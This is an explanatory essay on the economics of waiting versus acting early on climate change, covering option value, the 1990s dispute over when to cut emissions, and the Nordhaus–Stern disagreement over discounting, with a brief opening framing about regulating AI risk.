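# Waiting or acting early on climate change, and what the record implies for AI risk

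## The choice between waiting and acting early

Since the early 1990s, economists have disagreed over how quickly the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions. Warming may do severe harm, but cutting emissions takes money that people could spend on other things. Early action means accepting a substantial cost now, before anyone knows how large the harm will be. Wait-and-see means postponing costly restraint until people know more or restraint becomes cheaper.

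Governments face the same kind of choice over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei (2026) warns that worst-case outcomes will become far more likely if nobody acts. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious, responds to such worries by arguing that rules based on speculative harms can obstruct the experiments that would reveal the risk, so it is better to watch closely and step in fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but that waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

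### Basic terms

Abatement means cutting emissions below what they would otherwise be. A power company abates when it closes a coal plant early or replaces it with wind turbines.

An integrated assessment model is a computer model of the economy and the climate, used to compare policies. For any path of emissions, it calculates the cost of cutting emissions, the warming that follows, and the monetary value of the damage. The best known is DICE, built by the American economist William Nordhaus.

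The discount rate is the yearly rate at which economists mark down a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. Small differences in the rate matter greatly over long periods. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a $100 benefit a century from now, which is worth about $14 today at a rate of 2% but only $2 at 4%.

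The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A government that estimates this cost at $50 has reason to adopt any measure that prevents a tonne of emissions for less than that.

In a flow problem, harm depends on what people add this year. Aircraft noise is an example, because it ends when the flights end. In a stock problem, harm depends on what has accumulated. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, treat climate change as a stock problem because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, about 120 years by their figure. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes such a stock with one equation:

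dM/dt = βE − δM

Here M is the stock of accumulated pollutant, E is the yearly emissions, β is the share of emissions that enters the stock, and δ is the fraction of the stock that disappears naturally each year. When δ is small, most of the stock remains for decades after emissions stop.

### Option value

The theory of waiting under uncertainty began with decisions about land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government could leave the forests standing and still build the road later, but it could not undo their destruction. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar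 conclusion for activities with uncertain environmental costs, and held that an efficient policy will generally restrict them to some degree.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. An owner can develop a piece of land now, later or never, and cannot undo development. Write B₁(0) for the benefit of leaving the land alone in the first period. In the second period the land yields B₂(0, θ) if the owner has preserved it and B₂(1, θ) if the owner has developed it, where θ stands for whatever nobody yet knows. If the owner learns θ before making the second choice, leaving the land alone now is worth

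B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

where E means the average over all possible values of θ. If the owner learns nothing and has to go by averages, it is worth

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The upper expression is always at least as large as the lower one, because an owner who picks the better use in each case does at least as well as one who picks a single use for all cases. The difference between the two expressions is the option value, which is what the owner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion.

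The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the gain from waiting with a forest whose value is uncertain. Preserving the forest yields 320 if it turns out to be highly valuable and 60 if it turns out to have little value, while clearing it late yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits to learn its value can preserve the forest in the first case, getting 320, and clear it in the second, getting 140 instead of 60. As Fisher points out, the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

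Economists who study business investment developed the same logic. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) argues that most investment can be delayed and is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot get its money back. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their standard case is a firm that could build a factory today but doesn't know whether the price of its product will rise or fall next year. Waiting costs the firm a year's revenue but spares it a useless factory if the price falls. The firm should therefore build now only if the expected return covers both the cost of construction and the value of the option to wait, which it gives up by building.

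### Two irreversibilities

Climate policy resembles both the forest and the factory. Greenhouse gases stay in the air and do some permanent damage, which is a reason to cut emissions early, as with the forest. But abatement requires scrubbers, power stations and other equipment whose cost cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait, as with the factory. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes this tension as a choice between emitting too little today, to avoid irreversible environmental harm, and investing too little in pollution control, to avoid equipment that turns out to be wasted.

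Neither irreversibility matters without uncertainty. Pindyck imagines a wilderness that a developer wants to turn into a resort. If everyone knew what the wilderness and the resort would each be worth in every year for the next two centuries, they could decide by comparing costs and benefits, and nobody would later regret the decision. With climate change, people regret the money they sank into abatement if the harm turns out to be smaller than they feared, and the gas they have already emitted if it turns out to be larger.

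Acting early and waiting can both waste equipment. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, weighed the two risks in a passage that Gollier and colleagues quote. Cutting emissions early could mean scrapping machinery needlessly, while waiting could require a faster cut later, which would also force owners to scrap machinery before its time.

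In an example from Pindyck's 2001 paper, a one-point change in the rate at which a pollutant disappears reverses the choice between waiting and acting now. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of harm a year, but in ten years that figure will settle at either $10 or $30, with equal odds. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the stock disappears each year. Acting now brings a net gain of $0.5 billion compared with never acting, so a conventional analysis would approve the policy. But waiting ten years, and then acting only if the harm proves high, is better by another $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead, waiting is worse than acting now by $162 million. Pindyck gives about half a percent a year as the usual estimate for greenhouse gases, and at that rate the same equations give acting now an advantage of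 roughly $330 million.

Greater uncertainty, by contrast, favors waiting in this model. If the future harm is either nothing or $40 a ton, the average is unchanged, but at the original 2% decay the gain from waiting grows to $506 million, because money spent early would now be completely wasted half the time. Saphores and Carr also model a pollutant that accumulates and spending that cannot be recovered, but they find that emissions should fall immediately when uncertainty is large. Great uncertainty therefore does not by itself support either waiting or acting early.

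The results of larger models still depend on their assumptions. In his 2006 survey, Pindyck reports that Kolstad, in a second study from 1996, added learning to DICE and found that only the sunk cost of abatement mattered. Warming built up so slowly in the model that a later government could always compensate by cutting emissions a little more. Models that include a possible catastrophe can instead favour acting early. In one by Harry Clarke and William Reed, the result depends on the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If pollution has no effect on the hazard, people should pollute more, since restraint would not make them safer. If the hazard rises steeply with the stock of pollution, they should pollute less. Pindyck concluded that studies without catastrophes favoured moving slowly and studies with them favoured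 stricter cuts, but that the second group had assumed the catastrophe and had little evidence of how likely it was.

The choice also depends on attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues compare a society that expects better science with an otherwise identical one that does not. Expecting better science leads to more prevention today only if people's prudence (their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier) is more than twice their aversion to risk. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) models a planner who distrusts the available probabilities and expects to learn more about the damage later. The best policy in this model starts with a substantial response and adjusts it once the information arrives. A model that allows only one all-or-nothing decision excludes this option of acting now and adjusting later.

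### A worked example

In a simple example, a government faces a 20% chance of a loss of 100. Acting now costs 10 and prevents the loss. Acting later costs 15, but by then the government knows whether the danger is real and pays only if it is. All figures are discounted to today's money.

If late action prevents the whole loss, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 15 = 3, less than the 10 it costs to act now. If late action prevents only half the loss, the government pays 15 and suffers a loss of 50 whenever the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.2 × 65 = 13, and acting now is better. The two choices have the same expected cost when late action prevents 65% of the loss.

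If instead nobody learns anything, the government must either pay 15 for certain or do nothing and face an expected loss of 20. Both are worse than paying 10 today.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, late action prevents the whole loss | 3 |
| Wait, learn the truth, late action prevents 65% of it | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, late action prevents half of it | 13 |
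| Wait, learn nothing, act anyway and prevent the whole loss | 15 |
| Wait, learn nothing, never act | 20 |

The example also clears up a confusion about the size of option value. If late action is fully effective, the freedom to postpone saves 7, because the government spends 3 on average instead of 10. The information is worth 12 to a government that has already decided to wait, because it lowers the cost from 15 to 3. Fisher treated the environmental and financial versions of option value as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the environmental version, which is the value of learning to somebody who has kept the choice open, from the financial version, which is the net value of keeping it open.

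### Five conditions under which waiting pays

Changing the numbers in the example yields five conditions.

Waiting makes sense only if the knowledge arrives in time. If late action is fully effective, waiting costs 3 when the truth comes out and 15 when it does not, so it beats acting now only if the chance of learning the truth is above 42%. Time alone does not guarantee a chance that high. In the model by Barnett and colleagues, the event that reveals the damage becomes more likely as the planet warms, so society learns partly by letting the problem grow. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines a harder case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, so someone who merely waits learns nothing.

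The case for waiting also depends on late action being effective. The 65% threshold is specific to this example, but any stock problem has a similar one, and each year of emissions adds to what a late policy must deal with. A tipping point, beyond which damage becomes far worse, could suddenly make late action less effective. Pindyck cites work by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel in which the location of the tipping point is unknown and the best policy keeps the stock of pollution within fixed bounds.

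A third condition is that the price of restraint falls even if no one practises it. If the price of late action had fallen to 5, a government could wait, learn nothing, act anyway and still pay less than 10, as long as late action prevented the whole loss. But when the price falls because researchers work on the problem and firms build the equipment, a world that waits misses out on the saving. Barnett and colleagues include this effect in their model, where past spending on research raises the chance of discovering a clean technology.

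Waiting is also safer when people can reverse the harm. In the case where late action prevents half the loss, waiting costs 13. If people could then repair 20 of the remaining 50 at no expense, waiting would cost 9 and would again be the better choice. The decay rate represents this reversibility in Pindyck's 2001 model, since much of the harm reverses by itself when a pollutant disappears quickly.

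Finally, the example assumes that a later government will pay 15 as soon as it learns that the danger is real. If it might not, and late action is otherwise fully effective, waiting is the better choice only when the chance that it acts is above 59%. Political rigidity can also count against early action. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, groups it with sunk costs, because a policy that politicians cannot easily loosen commits society to further spending even after good news.

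Small shortfalls add up across the conditions. Suppose the truth has an 80% chance of coming out in time, the government then has an 80% chance of acting on it, and late action prevents 80% of the loss. Any one of these shortfalls alone leaves the cost of waiting between 5 and 7, below the cost of 10 for acting now. All three together raise it to about 11.5, which makes acting now cheaper. An argument for waiting therefore has to satisfy all the conditions at once, and the climate cases that follow test them.

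## The 1990s dispute over when to cut emissions

In 1992 governments agreed, in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. They did not specify that level, and economists and climate scientists spent the rest of the decade arguing over how quickly emissions should fall.

### Deciding in steps

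*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) splits the problem into two decisions. For 1992 to 2002, a government chooses between moderate cuts through energy conservation alone and aggressive cuts that also involve switching to cleaner fuels. After 2002, it revises the policy using better science and takes the cheapest path that keeps warming within a target.

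Which start is cheaper depends on the target and on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

| Climate sensitivity | Moderate start is cheaper if the warming target is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

A government that would tolerate 3°C of warming could therefore start gently at any of these sensitivities, but one that wanted to stay below 2°C could start gently only if the sensitivity turned out to be low. In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued against negotiating emission targets and timetables first. They wanted rich countries to spend the decade on research into cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries.

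Alan Manne and Richard Richels compared emission limits to insurance. Their 1992 book *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* combined a model of what the limits would cost with a method for choosing them under uncertainty. In *The Greenhouse Debate* (1995), they described the task as finding a hedge, a policy that balances the risk of waiting against the risk of acting too soon.

Manne later tested the idea in seven models, including MERGE, which he had built with Richels. His results appear in a workshop volume, *Climate Change* (1996), edited by Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues. Each model had a base case and a bad case, in which climate sensitivity was 2.3°C higher and the damage from warming was 7.8 times as large. These values came from surveys of expert opinion and represented the worst 5% of each distribution. Manne treated the two as independent, so the chance of both together was 0.25%.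 The planner would learn which case was true just after 2020.

Until 2020, the best path on average was close to the best path for the base case alone. None of the seven models held global emissions steady before 2020. Most yielded a small carbon tax of $5 to $10 a ton in 2000, rising over time. If the bad case then came true, the carbon price jumped above $100 a ton, and above $1,000 in some models, as the world abruptly switched to deeper emissions cuts.

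The low odds assigned to the bad case explain much of this result. In a typical model, the right price in 2000 was about $10 a ton if the base case was certain and roughly ten times as much if the bad case was certain. Weighting the two prices by their odds gives an average of $10.23, so the bad case barely raises the price. If its chance were one in three, the average would be $40. This is only a rough guide to what the models calculate, but it suggests that the case for a gentle start depended heavily on treating the bad case as very unlikely.

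Hedging studies also assumed a date by which people would learn more. In *Fixing global carbon emissions*, Yohe and colleagues (1998) objected that these studies, including Yohe's own earlier work, made arbitrary guesses about how and when that learning would happen.

### The case for cutting later

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published illustrative paths that stabilized carbon dioxide at levels from 350 to 750 parts per million (ppm), with emissions falling below business as usual immediately. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) pointed out that nobody had checked whether such paths allowed a realistic transition away from fossil fuels. They drew new paths, now called the WRE paths after their initials, that reach the same concentrations but follow business as usual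 at first.

Wigley (2019) recalled in *The WRE concentration stabilization profiles* that the higher the final concentration, the longer emissions can stay on the no-policy path. The path to the lowest level, 350 ppm, required overshooting the target and then, for a short period, removing more carbon from the air than people emitted. The path to 550 ppm attracted the most attention. In 1996 the world emitted just under 7 billion tonnes of carbon. On the 550 ppm path, annual emissions rose by about 4 billion tonnes over 40 years, fell by about 2 billion over the next 40, and then fell faster.

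Supporters of later cuts gave four reasons, most of which Richels, Edmonds, Wigley and Howard Gruenspecht set out in the 1996 workshop volume. One was the return on capital. If removing a ton of carbon costs $100 in both 1996 and 2020, and investments earn 5% a year, then $31 invested in 1996 grows enough to pay for removing a ton in 2020.

They also pointed to the slow turnover of equipment. Power plants, houses and transport systems last for decades, and their owners built them expecting certain fuel prices. A sudden limit on emissions would force some owners to scrap working equipment, while a later one would let them replace it as it wore out. Technical progress was another reason to wait. Solar power, biomass and energy efficiency had all become cheaper and would become cheaper still with steady research, so it made sense to burn most of the permitted carbon while the alternatives were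 expensive.

The remaining reason was that oceans and plants have longer to absorb gas emitted early, so a path with high early emissions permits slightly more carbon in total. At Pindyck's decay rate for greenhouse gases of half a percent a year, about 18% of a tonne emitted in 2000 would have left the air by 2040.

Models that compared the two routes to 550 ppm supported this reasoning. The IPCC reported in its 2001 assessment that the WRE path was cheaper in these models than the IPCC's own earlier path. A follow-up exercise used the models to find the cheapest path, and emissions on that path also tended to stay near business as usual in the early years and fall more sharply later. Richels and Edmonds had already concluded in *The economics of stabilizing atmospheric CO2 concentrations* (1995) that the timing of emissions affected the total cost as much as the target did.

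In 1996, Richels and his co-authors estimated how much flexibility would save under a proposal that rich countries cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2010 and hold them there. In four models, letting countries make the cuts wherever they were cheapest reduced the cost by well over half. Letting them also choose when to cut raised the saving to more than 80%. Much of that saving therefore came from trade between countries rather than from waiting.

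These comparisons assumed that everyone knew the ceiling in advance, and they ignored any difference in climate damage between cutting emissions early and cutting them late. They therefore included the savings from waiting but left out most of its risks.

The supporters of later cuts did not recommend doing nothing. Richels and his co-authors warned that the total amount of carbon that could be emitted was finite, so nobody could postpone the cuts indefinitely, and in their example it was too small to allow business as usual even at the start. Manne wrote that "delay should not be confused with inaction." In a 1997 technical paper, the IPCC added that governments would have to act during the business-as-usual years to make emissions fall afterwards. According to Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998), people often took the WRE article as an argument for no action, when they should have learned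 from it to distinguish action from abatement. A government that funds research or changes its building codes is acting, even if emissions do not fall for years.

### The reply from inertia

Michael Grubb, an energy economist at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, replied in the same workshop volume that each economic argument for delay had a counterpart in favor of early cuts. He accepted that equipment turns over slowly but argued that this favored starting early, because owners replace some of it every year and it is cheapest to choose a cleaner power station when they are building one anyway. On the WRE path to 550 ppm, the world would first build at least as much new carbon-burning equipment as it had in 1996, and would then have to replace much of it with carbon-free sources.

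The danger was greater if the target became stricter. Grubb supposed that the world followed the WRE path until 2020 and then discovered that it had to stay below 450 ppm. It would have about 30 years to dismantle or convert more than two-thirds of its carbon-burning infrastructure, which would be larger than it was in 1996. He doubted that governments that had put off action for decades would impose such a change. He also estimated that a later start would speed up warming, with temperatures rising more than 20% faster over the following 50 years on the WRE path to 550 ppm than on the IPCC's.

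Power stations and refineries are only part of this inertia. A coal plant depends on railways, ports and mines, and a sprawling city commits its residents to driving for generations. Grubb also denied that technology would improve on its own while governments waited. Companies do most energy research, and they do it where they expect a market. In work with Thierry Chapuis and Minh Ha-Duong, he found that if limits on emissions lead to innovation that makes later cuts cheap, it is best to start early and keep up steady pressure.

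Stephen Schneider and Lawrence Goulder compared research subsidies with carbon taxes in *Nature* in 1997. They argued that subsidies alone are an expensive way to reach an emissions target, because they make clean energy cheaper without raising the price of fossil fuels. A carbon tax discourages fossil fuel use immediately and also gives companies a reason to do research. Subsidies are still useful alongside the tax, because a company rarely captures the whole benefit of what it discovers.

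Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, turned the argument about inertia into numbers. Apart from scale factors, the yearly cost of abatement in their model, DIAM, is

x² + D²A²

Here x is the share of emissions that the world has cut, A is the change in that share over one year, and D is the number of years the energy system needs to change. The first term is the lasting cost of using less carbon, and the second is the cost of changing quickly. Raising the cut by one percentage point in a year adds as much to that year's cost as maintaining a 50% cut if D is 50 years, or a 20% cut if D is 20 years. Because the second term depends on the square of the speed, making the same total cut in half the time quadruples the adjustment cost per year and doubles it overall, before discounting.

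In most models of the time, D was effectively about 20 years, a reasonable average for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic, because buildings and roads last longer than machines and because, without special policies, new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential.

They then assumed that the ceiling could be 450, 550 or 650 ppm with equal odds, and that the planner would learn which in 2020. The table compares the best cut for 2020 under this uncertainty with the best cut when the ceiling is known from the start. The last two columns show how much total discounted cost rises if abatement begins in 2020 instead of 1997.

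| D (years) | Discount rate | Best cut in 2020, known 550 ppm | Best cut in 2020, uncertain ceiling | Best cut in 2020, known 450 ppm | Cost of delay, 550 ppm | Cost of delay, 450 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 7% | 14% | 24% | +10% | +70% |
| 50 | 5% | 4% | 11% | 20% | +8% | +72% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% | 12% | 23% | +3% | +25% |
| 20 | 5% | 3% | 9% | 19% | +2% | +32% |

Uncertainty about the ceiling at least doubles the best cut, even though the average ceiling is still 550 ppm. This is because the extra cost of rushing to meet 450 ppm after preparing for 550 is much larger than the money wasted by cutting too much for a ceiling of 650. The table also supports Wigley, Richels and Edmonds under their own assumptions, since waiting until 2020 would add at most 10% to the cost if the world knew that 550 ppm was safe.

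The later the planner would learn the ceiling, the larger the best early cut. With D at 50 years and a 3% discount rate, the best cut in 2020 rose from 14% to 21% if the planner would not know the ceiling until 2035. This bears directly on Yohe's complaint, because changing a guess about when the planner would learn the ceiling raised the recommended cut by half.

Manne's planner also learned the truth around 2020, yet needed to do very little before then. This was mainly because of Manne's assumptions rather than his choice of model. DIAM was one of the seven models in his comparison, and under his assumptions it also let emissions grow until 2020, though only modestly. Ha-Duong and colleagues gave the strict ceiling a chance of one in three, while Manne gave his bad case one in 400. They also treated the ceiling as a limit that nobody could exceed at any price, whereas most of Manne's models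 could accept more damage if preventing it cost too much. Neither side had good evidence of how likely the bad outcome was. The equal odds on three ceilings were a convenient assumption, and Manne's figure depended on treating two expert surveys as independent.

Later research qualified the case for early cuts in two ways. Ha-Duong and colleagues had expected that adding cost reductions from experience to a model with inertia would strengthen that case. When Schwoon and Tol built such a model, they found that experience added little to the best early cut and might even reduce it. *Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy* argues that costly adjustment is a good reason to phase in a limit on emissions, but not a carbon price. Firms facing a high price will still change slowly when changing fast is expensive, so the best price may start high and fall.

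### Whether expected learning favors waiting

Economists also asked whether the prospect of better information should raise or lower abatement today. The argument about forests suggests raising it, while Kolstad's work with DICE pointed toward lowering it. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph's 1997 article *Global warming, irreversibility and learning* showed that the forest argument does not automatically apply to warming.

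Today's emissions restrict a later government only if bad news would make it want to take some of that carbon back out of the air. If it would only want to emit less than planned, it can do so, and the permanence of earlier emissions gives no extra reason for caution today. In a model like DICE, a later government can almost always make the adjustment it wants by emitting less, so expecting to learn more tends to favor somewhat higher emissions now.

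A strict ceiling removes much of that freedom. On the business-as-usual path that Ha-Duong and colleagues used, carbon dioxide would pass 450 ppm around 2030, ten years after their planner learned the truth. An energy system that needs 50 years to change can do so in ten only at great expense. Kolstad's conclusion holds where emissions can fall quickly and damage has no threshold, and it weakens if either condition fails.

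### What governments did and where emissions went

Governments rejected flexible timing in their first binding agreement, the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which set fixed near-term targets for rich countries. Toman, Morgenstern and Anderson (1998) noted in *The Economics of “When” Flexibility* that the protocol gave countries freedom over which gases to cut and where, but little over when.

Global emissions nevertheless roughly followed the delayed path. Aldy and Zeckhauser (2020), in *Three Prongs for Prudent Climate Policy*, reported that carbon dioxide emissions had risen 60% since 1990. The Global Carbon Project put 2025 emissions from fossil fuels and cement at about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or a little over 10 billion tonnes of carbon. The WRE path to 550 ppm gives just under 10 billion tonnes of carbon for that year, if emissions are assumed to rise in a straight line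 from their 1996 level to the path's peak. On that path, emissions would not start to fall until the mid-2030s.

The 1997 study's figures imply business-as-usual emissions of about 11.1 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020. Its hedging strategies allowed between 9.6 and 10.1 billion when the planner learned the ceiling that year. Actual emissions in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, were about 10 billion. The world thus emitted roughly what advocates of early action had recommended, but not necessarily because it followed their advice. The advocates measured cuts against a forecast of steady growth, and emissions can fall below a forecast because economies grow differently or fuel prices change.

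The choice of target mattered more. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C. Ha-Duong and colleagues noted that 450 to 500 ppm of carbon dioxide, together with the other greenhouse gases, has about the same effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide. At a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C, that would eventually bring 2.5°C of warming. The Paris target was therefore at least as strict as the lowest of their three ceilings, for which the best path had emissions peaking in 2015 at 8.7 to 9.2 billion tonnes of carbon. Actual emissions were already higher by then and were still rising ten years later. In their 1997 model, delay was expensive under that ceiling, and starting cuts in 2020 added between 25% and 72% to the cost. Those percentages leave out the later fall in the price of solar power, which made late cuts cheaper than anyone in the debate had assumed.

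Supporters of delay had counted on research during the waiting period, but governments at first spent less on it. In the rich countries that belong to the International Energy Agency, public spending on energy research peaked around 1980, after the oil crises, and was still falling for much of the 1990s. That decade, which Lempert and Hammitt had wanted to devote to preparation, had some of the lowest public spending on energy research since those crises. Spending recovered after 2000, but as a share of national income it has remained well below its 1980 level.

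## Nordhaus's gradual ramp and the Stern Review

Most models in the 1990s debate took a ceiling on carbon dioxide as given and calculated the cheapest way to stay below it. William Nordhaus, of Yale University, asked how much warming was worth preventing. Since 1992 successive versions of his DICE model have supported a policy ramp, in which a modest carbon price starts at once and rises steadily over decades. In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, used a similar model to argue for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus and Stern differed mainly over how much weight to give people who will live a century or more from now.

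### How DICE works

DICE joins a simple climate to a standard model of economic growth. In the 2007 version, each ten-year period runs through six steps.

1. Labor, capital and technology produce the world's output, Y, which grows mainly because technology improves.
2. Production releases σ(1 − μ)Y of carbon, where σ is the carbon per dollar of output without any policy and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents.
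3. The carbon spreads between the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean. Climate sensitivity is 3°C, but the oceans delay the warming by decades.
4. Warming of T degrees destroys about 0.28 × T² percent of output, which is 2.5% at 3°C and 8% at 5.3°C.
5. Abatement uses up a further share of output, proportional to μ raised to the power 2.8. Cutting emissions by half therefore costs about seven times as much as cutting them by a quarter.
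6. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, which adds to the capital available in the next period.

Nordhaus then has a computer search for the path of saving and abatement that gives the highest total welfare:

W = Σ L(t) × U(c(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t

Here L(t) is the number of people alive in year t, c(t) is what each of them consumes, and U is the welfare they get from it. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts future welfare only because it comes later.

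On the best path, the carbon price in each year equals both the cost of preventing one more tonne of emissions and the social cost of carbon.

Nordhaus published the 2007 version of the model in his book *A Question of Balance* (2008). Reason's *The Cost of Cooling the Climate* reports that version's best prices per ton of carbon, which are 3.67 times the prices per ton of carbon dioxide. The last column of the table comes from the model's cost equation.

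| Year | Price per ton of carbon | Price per ton of CO₂ | Cut below emissions without policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $34 | $9 | about 14% |
| 2015 | $42 | $11 | about 16% |
| 2050 | $90 | $25 | about 25% |
| 2100 | $207 | $56 | about 43% |

On this path, warming since 1900 would reach about 2.6°C by 2100 and about 3.4°C by 2200. Without any policy, it would reach 3.1°C and 5.3°C. The ramp would therefore reduce warming by about 0.5°C by 2100 and 1.9°C by 2200, with most of its effect coming after this century.

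An earlier version started even lower. *The Economics of Inaction on Climate Change* (2006), a critique by Ackerman and Finlayson, reports that that version's best price was less than $10 a ton of carbon in 2005, rising to only $140 in 2195. Carbon Tax Center's *Is the Rift Between Nordhaus and Stern Evaporating with Rising Temperatures* (2014) points out that the price in Nordhaus's 2008 book took two decades to double and another 30 years to double again. The group, which campaigns for a carbon tax, proposed a much steeper path, starting at around $10 a ton of carbon dioxide and adding about $10 every year for at least a decade.

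### Why the price starts low

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today does most of its harm decades from now, and at the discount rates in DICE that harm counts for little in today's money. The carbon price rises later because the harm grows. Each degree of warming does more damage than the one before, and because damage is a share of output, a richer world loses more dollars to the same warming. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman explained in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that a higher interest rate strengthens the case for enjoying more now and postponing the pain.

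Two simplifications in DICE also favor a gentle start. The cost of abatement depends on the size of the cut but not its speed, so a government that starts slowly pays nothing extra for having to cut faster later. Clean technology also gets cheaper over time, whether or not anyone buys it. Michael Grubb had disputed both assumptions in the 1990s.

In the standard version of Nordhaus's model, the planner knows from the start how sensitive the climate is and how much damage warming will do, so waiting has no option value. The planner still goes slowly. The argument for the ramp therefore differs from the argument for wait-and-see, which depends on learning more later.

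### What the Stern Review estimated

The Stern Review appeared on 30 October 2006 and ran to nearly 700 pages. Its team estimated the cost of inaction with PAGE2002, an integrated assessment model built by Chris Hope of Cambridge University. They ran the model many times with different values for uncertain quantities such as climate sensitivity, so that the average included some very bad outcomes. McCarthy reported in *Inaction spells a world of floods, drought and economic disaster* that they put the cost of unchecked warming at the equivalent of losing at least 5% of consumption per person, "now and forever."

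This 5% covered losses in markets and the risk of catastrophe. Adding harm to health and the environment raised it to about 11%. Including stronger natural feedbacks, such as gas escaping from thawing permafrost, raised it to about 14%, and giving extra weight to losses in poor countries raised it to around 20%.

The 5% loss of consumption "now and forever" is the constant loss that would reduce welfare by the same amount as the losses the team projected, which were small at first and large later. The team modeled losses only to 2200 and assumed that the percentage lost in that year would continue indefinitely. At the Review's discount settings, a 1% loss of consumption in 200 years counts 82% as much as a 1% loss today. The years after 2200 therefore carry about four-fifths of the total weight, so the headline figure depended heavily on a period the team had not modeled.

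The Stern Review estimated the cost of holding greenhouse gases at about 550 ppm of carbon dioxide equivalent by adding up the extra expense of low-carbon technologies and comparing the result with estimates from existing economic models. Both methods gave around 1% of world output a year. According to Weitzman, emissions would have to fall by about 3% a year, starting almost immediately. He expected this to limit warming to about 2°C after a century, compared with 2.5°C on the more gradual paths that most economists preferred. But he thought the Review's cost estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

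Resilience's *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, a summary from the time of publication, gives the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide as at least $85 if governments did nothing, about nine times Nordhaus's price for 2010. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement because Nordhaus's price assumes that the world follows the best policy, which makes each further tonne less harmful. On a path that stabilized greenhouse gases, the Review's figure fell to between $25 and $30, about three times Nordhaus's price.

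Critics also objected to the damage estimates. Tol and Yohe (2006) complained that the Review counted risk twice and assumed that people would stay just as vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or more, however rich they became. Stern's team replied in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007) that their case rested mainly on detailed evidence about physical impacts, such as changes in water supply and sea level. They called economic modeling over centuries inevitably "grossly simplistic."

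### The Ramsey rule

Most of the dispute came down to a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the underlying theory in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, ρ is the pure rate of time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

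The Review used ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives r = 1.4%. Nordhaus used ρ = 1.5% and η = 2, which gives r = 5.5% with g = 2%. A dollar of damage in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. The table changes the Review's values one at a time until they match Nordhaus's.

| Values | Discount rate | Value today of $1 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| Same, but ρ = 1.5% | 2.8% | 6 cents |
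| Same, but η = 2 | 2.7% | 7 cents |
| Same, but ρ = 1.5% and η = 2 | 4.1% | 1.7 cents |
| Nordhaus, with g = 2% | 5.5% | 0.4 cents |

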